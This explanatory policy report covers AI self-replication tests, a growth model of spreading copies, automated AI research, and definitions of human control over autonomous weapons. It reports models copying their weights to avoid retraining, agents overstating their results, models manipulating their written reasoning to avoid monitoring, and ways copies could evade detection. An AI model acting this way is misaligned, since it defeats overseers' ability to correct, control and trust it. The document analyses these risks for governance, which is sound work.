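In October 2026 Anthropic looked at much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months from copying themselves across devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. Saxton (2026) reported in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman's team bought 15 TV boxes at about $55 each and ran one model across all of them at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a 300-word page would take roughly 17 minutes. In a separate test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

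That test had left a security hole in every device, so the researchers called the result an upper bound, and they wrote that they did not yet have "a full rogue replicator". Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) went further and said that the experiments did not show self-replication at all, because the model in control ran somewhere else. They have a point on the usual definition, since a copy that still depends on the original model is not yet a working copy. The warning also rests on Zhou and Freeman's forecast that models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. These models could already do many of the steps individually, but made mistakes when they had to do them in a row.

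While these scores rose, the leading companies loosened their rules on replication. Under Anthropic's policy for releasing models, the ability to replicate at first triggered stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues found that the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Governments that want a capability threshold for replication can therefore borrow less from company policy than they could have in 2023.

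### Would a system copy itself unasked?

In nearly all of these tests, a person told the system to replicate. By late 2025, AISI had not seen any model try to replicate without being told to, although models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Some models have tried to copy themselves under particular conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. Researchers had trained it on documents that described a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5 per cent. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate while running a service under pressure.

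The second result is harder to interpret, because starting more copies is a normal way to keep a busy service running. If an engineer asks an agent to keep a website up during a sale, starting three copies may be fine, but not if the agent was allowed only two. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which tests agents while an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of their service, therefore treats replication as especially risky when an agent ignores a quota or an instruction not to multiply.

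Even a model that never replicates unasked could end up running where nobody controls it. One person can tell it to copy itself and then do nothing more, and the copies can pass the instruction on, as they did in the four-machine chain.

### When a population of copies grows

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by how many people each patient infects, and the same arithmetic applies to copies of an AI. Here, R is the average number of working copies that one copy starts before someone shuts it down. In an invented example that begins with 100 copies, an R of 1.5 gives 150 copies in the next generation, then 225, and about 5,800 in the tenth. An R of 0.8 gives 80, then 64, and about 11 in the tenth.

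If a copy starts a new one every four days on average, R is the number of days a copy survives divided by four.

| Average time before shutdown | R | Copies in the tenth generation, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 1.5 | about 5,800 |
| 4 days | 1.0 | 100 |
| 3.2 days | 0.8 | about 11 |
| 2 days | 0.5 | fewer than 1 |

Cutting the detection time from 6 days to 3.2 turns growth into decline. Defenders can get the same result by making new machines harder to enter. If a copy needed 8 days to find its next computer, R would be 0.75 even with 6 days before shutdown.

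Defenders therefore don't need to find every copy at once. As long as they keep looking and R stays below 1, they can miss some each week and the population will still die out. But the average can hide a few copies on forgotten machines, which may survive for months and could keep the whole population going while defenders quickly remove the rest.

Chance matters most at the start, when there are few copies. If copying and shutdown both happen at random, a single copy with R = 1.5 has a two in three chance that its whole line dies out. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 2 per cent. An early response is therefore far more effective than the same effort a month later.

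The real values of R are unknown. In the Palisade tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intruder. At one copy an hour for 10 days, R would be 240, but each copy would have to find 240 suitable and badly protected machines. If finding one such machine took a month, R would be about a third. R therefore depends almost entirely on the search for machines, which the Palisade tests did not include.

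### Could copies survive outside a laboratory?

Sceptics' first objection is that the copies would be expensive to run. The smaller Qwen models need a graphics processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. An AI would have to keep earning that much, or the copies would stop when the bills came due. Stealing computing power would avoid this problem. Guan and colleagues point out that their worm ran on other people's machines, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. Stolen cloud accounts would work similarly, since they have already passed identity checks and the bill goes to someone else. But theft also gives the victim a reason to investigate, and a firm is less likely to overlook a doubled bill than a slow server.

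A cloud company can also close an account, and a company that runs a closed model can block an agent that depends on it. This is a strong defence against agents that consist only of text files and use a closed model. It does not stop an open-weight model on a stolen machine, because no company can cut off the copy's access to its model. Guan and colleagues describe central safety controls as irrelevant in that case. Open-weight models were about four to eight months behind closed ones in AISI's 2025 report, which suggests that an ability found first in a closed model may reach freely available ones within a year.

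The sceptics' best argument is that powerful models are too large to copy unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thought it infeasible for a model as powerful as Mythos to replicate at present, and worried more about human attackers who use AI. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests was about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI routinely move files of that size. This would help a copy hide mainly at organisations that already run large models, which are also the ones with suitable processors. The same transfer would be easy to notice on a dentist's office network, if anyone were monitoring it.

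Smaller models avoid much of this but are less capable. On his home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, Saxton gave a model with 1 billion parameters three devices to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. A model that makes such mistakes is unlikely to manage a long series of steps on unfamiliar machines. So for now, a copy tends to be either capable but easy to notice, or easy to hide but unreliable. The sceptics are right about today's frontier models, but their case weakens as small models become able to do what only large ones could do a year earlier.

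Ordinary security measures would lower R whether a person or an AI started the spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists repairing known flaws, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing networks into separate parts. These work best where someone looks after the machines. Zhou and Freeman expected a replicator on household devices to double only every few days, but it would have no central point to switch off, and the owner of a cheap TV box may never install an update. Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), advised making systems harder to enter and preparing for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay".

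## How far can AI systems learn and improve without people?

AI agents now do much of the coding and routine experimenting in AI research, and in at least one test a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. People still pick most of the questions, judge the results and decide what to release. A copy of an AI system starts with the same abilities as the original, but a system that learns can gain abilities nobody has tested. One that does research can also help build a more capable successor.

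### Three meanings of autonomous learning

People often use "autonomous learning" to mean different things. One is learning that continues after a system's release. The system acts, records something about the result and acts a little differently next time. A spam filter does this by adjusting a set of numbers called weights. In most large language models, the weights stay fixed after release. An agent built on one, such as the customer-service agent that drifts into granting refunds, usually learns by saving notes and reading them before its next task. An engineer can read and delete those notes. Undoing a change in the weights is harder, because no single weight corresponds to "grant refunds".

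People choose where such a system learns but don't control what it encounters there. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up abusive language from Twitter users, and the company took it offline within a day.

Autonomous learning can also mean training a model on tasks and feedback that AI generates. Suppose a developer wants a model to write better programs. Another model writes 10,000 small programming tasks, each with tests that a correct answer must pass. The model in training tries each task several times, and software runs the tests and adjusts the model's weights to make successful answers more likely. The developer then repeats the process with harder tasks, and nobody reads most of them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way in 2017, by playing against itself. It studied no human games, though people had given it the rules.

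In this kind of training, people choose the types of task, the scoring and when to stop. The scoring matters most, because if a model can pass a test by deleting it, the training will reward that too. The method works best when a computer can check the answers. This may explain a finding by Epoch AI, a research group, that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics.

The third meaning is AI that carries out AI research. A research project involves deciding what to work on, designing an idea to try, writing the code, running the experiment, analysing the results and reporting them. AI can do some of these steps while people do the rest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into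 use.

Some experiments leave more to the AI. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is listed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), coding agents modify their own code, and the system selects which agents to keep by their scores on programming tests. Parts of the search process stay fixed, so the agents cannot change everything about how they improve.

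| Meaning | What changes | Where the feedback comes from | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after release | The notes or weights of a system in use | Users and surroundings | Choose what it learns from and reset it |
| Training on AI-made tasks | The weights of a model before release | Automatic tests and other models | Choose the scoring, stop the training and test the result |
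| AI doing AI research | The next model | Experiments | Set priorities, judge results and approve releases |

These processes can overlap. An AI system that does research might design the tasks that train its successor, which might then keep notes after release. But a spam filter can learn continuously without being able to design a better spam filter. Recursive self-improvement requires AI research, so most of the 2026 evidence comes from that field.

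### What AI can do in research

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Skilled people do the tasks first, and the time they take sets each task's length. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks. They estimated that horizons double every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

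The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. In every version, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be 12 or 62.

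A researcher also can't rely on a model to finish a 27-hour job, because half the attempts at that length fail. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

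AI has done better at choosing the next experiment, which also takes judgement. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill would not affect the result. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is the strongest evidence that AI is gaining research judgement as well as programming skill, but eight tasks are a small sample, and the researchers had already chosen the questions.

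Anthropic tested models on a different kind of judgement, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It estimated that experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's 92 answers about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60 per cent at its highest effort, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In two other studies, AI had to produce something new and did much worse. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, further credit for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear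 rejections.

The logs show that both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But bias alone can't easily explain scores this low, and their objections resembled many that the AI reviewers had raised.

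In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such methods.

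These findings are fairly consistent. AI is strong when someone has defined the problem and an experiment can show which answer is better, but much weaker when it has to notice that a whole approach is failing and start again. The two negative studies together cover only three research problems. Companies have also released stronger models since then, so the studies are better evidence about the summer of 2026 than about 2027.

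### How much of their own research do the companies give to AI?

By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This figure measures only how long the agents ran, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as three days of research output. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full day to the total. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent days per researcher.

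OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, The Rundown AI reported. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of this gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success rates also vary a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when checking on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex tasks in writing the code that runs a finished model.

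People still give AI agents much of their direction. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. OpenAI staff interviewed about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra credited those ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

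Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so an outside check is valuable.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, the scores would have grown only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help (1 plus a fifth of 0.9).

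Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the method of analysis, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. The comparison has no control group, because nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without AI.

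Anthropic and its evaluator, METR, also read some evidence differently. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Many readers would call that two. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Governments would have the same kind of argument over a treaty with a capability threshold.

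### When does progress feed on itself?

A simple model shows when AI research would keep speeding up. In the model, AI does all the research and the number of computer chips stays the same, but more efficient AI gets more research out of those chips. The number r is how many times AI efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the last one, but more efficient AI also works faster. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.8 (2 to the power of 1.5). The second doubling needs twice the work at 2.8 times the speed, so it takes 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.4, and the second doubling takes 17 months.

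| Doubling of total research | Months if r = 0.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Efficiency after all five | 5.7 times | 32 times | 181 times |

Five doublings take less than three years when r is 1.5 and more than eleven years when it is 0.5. In the slow case, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the fast case, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months. That can't happen, so something outside the model, such as the limits of the chips, would have to slow progress first.

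Nobody knows r for frontier research, because companies have added chips, staff and AI agents at the same time, which makes the effect of research effort alone difficult to separate. METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't resolve this either, because a company that suddenly gains thousands of AI assistants will speed up even if r is 0.5. The extra speed would then fade unless the company kept adding chips or people.

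### Computing power and slow experiments

The model also assumes that faster AI means faster research, but some steps take the same time however clever the researcher is. Suppose a project needs 20 days of thinking and coding, followed by a 10-day training run. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 12 days instead of 30. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project still takes just over 10 days, so speeding up this part alone can't make the project more than three times as fast.

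Chips are limited too. A company with ten thousand AI researchers may have ten thousand ideas but enough chips to test only fifty, and running the AI researchers also takes chips. OpenAI named computing power as one constraint on its progress. It also expects researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Checking may become one of those tasks. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In mathematics, a careful reader or a computer can find such errors. A flaw in a training method might not show up until after weeks of computing.

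AI can get around some of these limits. If it chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, the same chips produce more useful results. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models before starting a large run, though this works less well for ideas that only help at large scale. Shortages of computing power may therefore lower r without bringing it below 1. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

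### How near is full automation?

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and found that, if the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, who quotes Todd, thinks a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn, the system would set its own research questions and need less supervision, but people would still oversee it.

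Recent surprises support these forecasts. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

However, Todd's forecast depends on a short run of data from one company and on a measure that Claude helps to score. Claude probably took over the easiest tasks first. Its share could rise quickly from 26 to 80 per cent and then stall, because the remaining tasks might be the ones that Kirgis and colleagues found agents were very bad at.

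Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks make AI look much more capable than it is at real work. Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, the forecast was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Researchers may have asked for some things that nobody could have done, whereas people have usually completed the tasks in a benchmark, but this seems unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold gap.

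The researcher Ege Erdil gave a slower forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, but Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid run of self-improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

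Both sides accept that AI has become very good at well-defined tasks, but they disagree about whether research judgement will improve at a similar speed. *TasteVal* suggests that it might, while the rejected papers and METR's useless AI-designed tests suggest a longer wait. Full automation by the end of 2027 looks possible, but the evidence is too thin to call it the most likely outcome. Even the slower forecast of 2040 gives diplomats only slightly more time than governments have already spent discussing autonomous weapons.

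### A test on Monday and a different system on Friday

Regulators normally approve a product and expect it to stay the same. Suppose a shop tests its customer-service agent on 1,000 calls on Monday and finds no improper refunds. If the test calls resemble real ones, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of improper refunds is below about 0.3 per cent. From Tuesday the agent saves notes on which answers end calls quickly, and by Friday these may include offering a refund to anyone who sounds annoyed. The 0.3 per cent figure applies only to the agent as it was on Monday.

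The same change in a weapon could kill people. A drone might update how it recognizes army trucks, using a week of video in which soldiers hid their trucks under farm tarpaulins. It could then attack farm trucks, which the version that passed its tests would have left alone. China lists learning during use among the features of the weapons it would ban.

A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the system after the test and updating it only when a new version has passed. This gives up some of the benefit of learning, because a frozen drone can't adapt when the enemy changes its camouflage. Retesting also has to keep up with new versions. If a full test takes three weeks and the system changes every week, the version that testers approve will be about three weeks old.

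Training on AI-made tasks is easier to handle because it can end before release, so testers can examine the finished model. They may still miss something, because nobody has read most of the tasks and the model may have learned tricks the testers don't check for.

When AI does the research, each successor model needs its own approval. Faster research means more models to test and possibly less time to test each one. AI could help write the tests, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, so for now people would have to write them even as AI sped up the research.

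Developers can also watch a system while it runs, which may catch changes that the tests missed. One common method is to read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", as Kahn reported. Newer models can manipulate their written reasoning, and they sometimes complete multi-step tasks without writing any.

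## What does it take for humans to stay in control?

Developers can watch a system by reading its reasoning, but watching is only part of control. People also need to understand what the system may do, have a real chance to refuse, and answer for the result. Many AI systems now act too often for anyone to approve each step, so people need other ways to stay in control, above all a lasting ability to stop the system. In 2026 some AI agents got around restrictions their developers had set, and some of the people affected heard about it only months later.

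### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase grew out of an argument about British drones. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published guidance describing a hypothetical drone that would search an area for a type of target and report what it found to a supervisor. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire by itself, and that this could be legal if the software applied the laws of war properly. In March 2013 a defence minister nonetheless promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control".

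Both statements can be true only if "human control" means very little, which was the complaint in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). Article 36 is a British campaign group that takes its name from the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. It pointed out that a person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a bare promise of human control rules out nothing. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

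- **Information.** The operator and the planners know what surrounds the target, why anyone or anything suggested it, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
- **Action.** A person has to do something to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for what happens.

One attack can include several targets, such as three trucks in a convoy. But if the drone then flies on to the next village, someone has to look at the new surroundings before it attacks there for control to remain meaningful. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must, at a minimum, involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

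### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 listed what an operator needs, but left open what makes control meaningful in general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for an answer in the philosophy of free will. They started from a theory that people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it can respond to good reasons against it, and only if that process is their own. A severe phobia can violate the first condition by stopping someone from crossing a street to help a stranger, however good the reasons for going. Brainwashing violates the second, because the reasons behind the action belong to somebody else.

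They turned this into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar station but would not do it with children nearby. A weapon tracks that reason only if it would hold fire with children there. A strike when the area is empty doesn't show whether it would.

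Good test results can therefore mislead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that was very good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs. Researchers then realised that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could pass its tests in the same way, by detecting churned-up mud instead of tanks.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving.

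The tracing condition can fail without anyone meaning harm. In one of their cases, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will respect them. The commanders accept that they are responsible but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so it is not under meaningful human control.

This account is more permissive than Article 36's in that it doesn't require a person to start each attack. A commander who knows exactly what a weapon will do in a certain stretch of sea could control it from a distance. The account also separates control from good behaviour, so a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is still in control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

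It is hard to decide whose reasons count and how reliably a system has to respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave both to the context, so a government could accept their conditions and still argue that a weapon responds reliably enough if it holds fire 95 per cent of the time when it encounters children.

### The American phrase and the Red Cross's limits

American policy refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The government calls "appropriate" a flexible term that varies with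 the weapon and the situation. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials have to approve most of them before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

Other parts of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for new instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must examine it again. Operators must also get clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

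President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 wording may be out of date. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for keeping the 2012 phrase without clarifying it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over rewriting them.

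Congress may write its own requirements for human judgment. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that sets out what a weapon must allow its operators to do, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end the attack, and take manual control if something fails. They would also receive monitoring data, and the system would record how it selected targets. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses. But testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, and the draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

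The International Committee of the Red Cross started from the weapon's use. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For all others it proposed limits:

- on targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature, for example tanks;
- on place, time and scale, so that a person can judge the likely effects in advance;
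- on situations, such as allowing use only where no civilians are present;
- on supervision, so that people can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

A drone that may attack only tanks, in ten square kilometres of empty desert, for half an hour, is fairly predictable even if nobody approves its targets. These limits replace much of the supervision an operator would otherwise have to provide. They also make the drone less useful, because the armies that want autonomy most are fighting near towns and roads.

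### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and journalists often describe human control by the person's place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon does both without further intervention. The Conversation gives the Patriot air-defence system, the Phalanx naval gun and mines as examples of the three.

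People use these terms loosely. A Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive has a category for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The claim is true only if launching a weapon counts as being in the loop, and by that definition every weapon, including a mine, has a human in the loop.

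The article in The Conversation adds a second loop, the policy loop, for writing the rules a weapon follows. Programmers type the targeting rules into a Patriot, so people control its policy as well as its trigger. A weapon that learned its own targeting rules would take people out of the policy loop even if someone still pressed the button. An officer might approve attacks on "hostile vehicles" without knowing that the weapon had started classifying more kinds of vehicles as hostile.

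### A hundred targets in 33 minutes

Suppose software gives an officer a list of 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong. The officer spends 20 seconds on each target before approving it, about as long as Israeli officers reported spending on each name in Gaza, and finishes the list in 33 minutes and 20 seconds. The number of wrong targets the officer finds depends on how long each check takes. The detection rates in this table are invented.

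| Time per target | Total time | Wrong targets found | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the officer approves the whole list | Almost none | 0 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 2 | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 8 | 2 |

Militaries may have enough staff to spend ten minutes checking each target, even in a war. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Ten minutes for each would take about 167 hours of work, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts, which a large military can supply. Delay is a stronger objection than staffing, since some targets move before the check is over.

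More time helps only if the officer can check something new. Early in the same war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A recent photograph might have shown an officer the error in 20 seconds, while an hour spent looking at the label would not have revealed it.

The definitions give different verdicts on the officer with 20 seconds per target.

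| Definition | Is this human control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes | A person approves every target before the attack |
| Article 36 | No | The officer acts and may be accountable, but has about five seconds for each of the four kinds of information |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably not | The officer would approve most of the wrong targets too, and may overrate the software |
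| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Unclear | The directive sets no minimum time or quality of review |
| Red Cross limits | Depends on the list | Tanks in a desert would fit the limits, people in a city would not |

The American directive may be even weaker here. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, and a program that only writes a list of targets arguably isn't one. The Red Cross limits have a similar gap, because they cover autonomous weapons, and here a person formally selects each target. Both sets of rules could therefore miss a machine that chooses targets for a person merely to confirm. The Senate draft would partly close this gap in the United States, since it also requires human judgment when the military uses AI to plan attacks, but it doesn't say how much.

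### Why people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked students to watch the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Students with an aid that was usually right caught only 59 per cent of the events that the aid failed to mention. They also often followed the aid when it was wrong, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

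Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to the officer's in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. People briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot gave them a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

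Both experiments gave people hard tasks and little training, and the drone task also gave them little information. The effect can be smaller in real decisions. In *Automation bias: a systematic review* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies, mostly from health care, and found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. A doctor who would have been wrong in 20 cases out of 100 without the advice would be wrong in about 25 with it.

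Experience with AI seems to help, though not at first. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly suspicious of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A half-day course could therefore make an officer worse at spotting the AI's errors.

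Better software may make the problem harder. If only 1 target in 100 is wrong, the officer sees one error every 33 minutes and gets used to saying yes. Airports face the same problem with baggage scanners, and some add fake images of weapons to the scans to see whether staff notice. An army could add five false targets to every list of 100 and block any attack on them. If the officer approves four of the five, that is good evidence that the approvals are not a meaningful check.

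### The powers behind ultimate control

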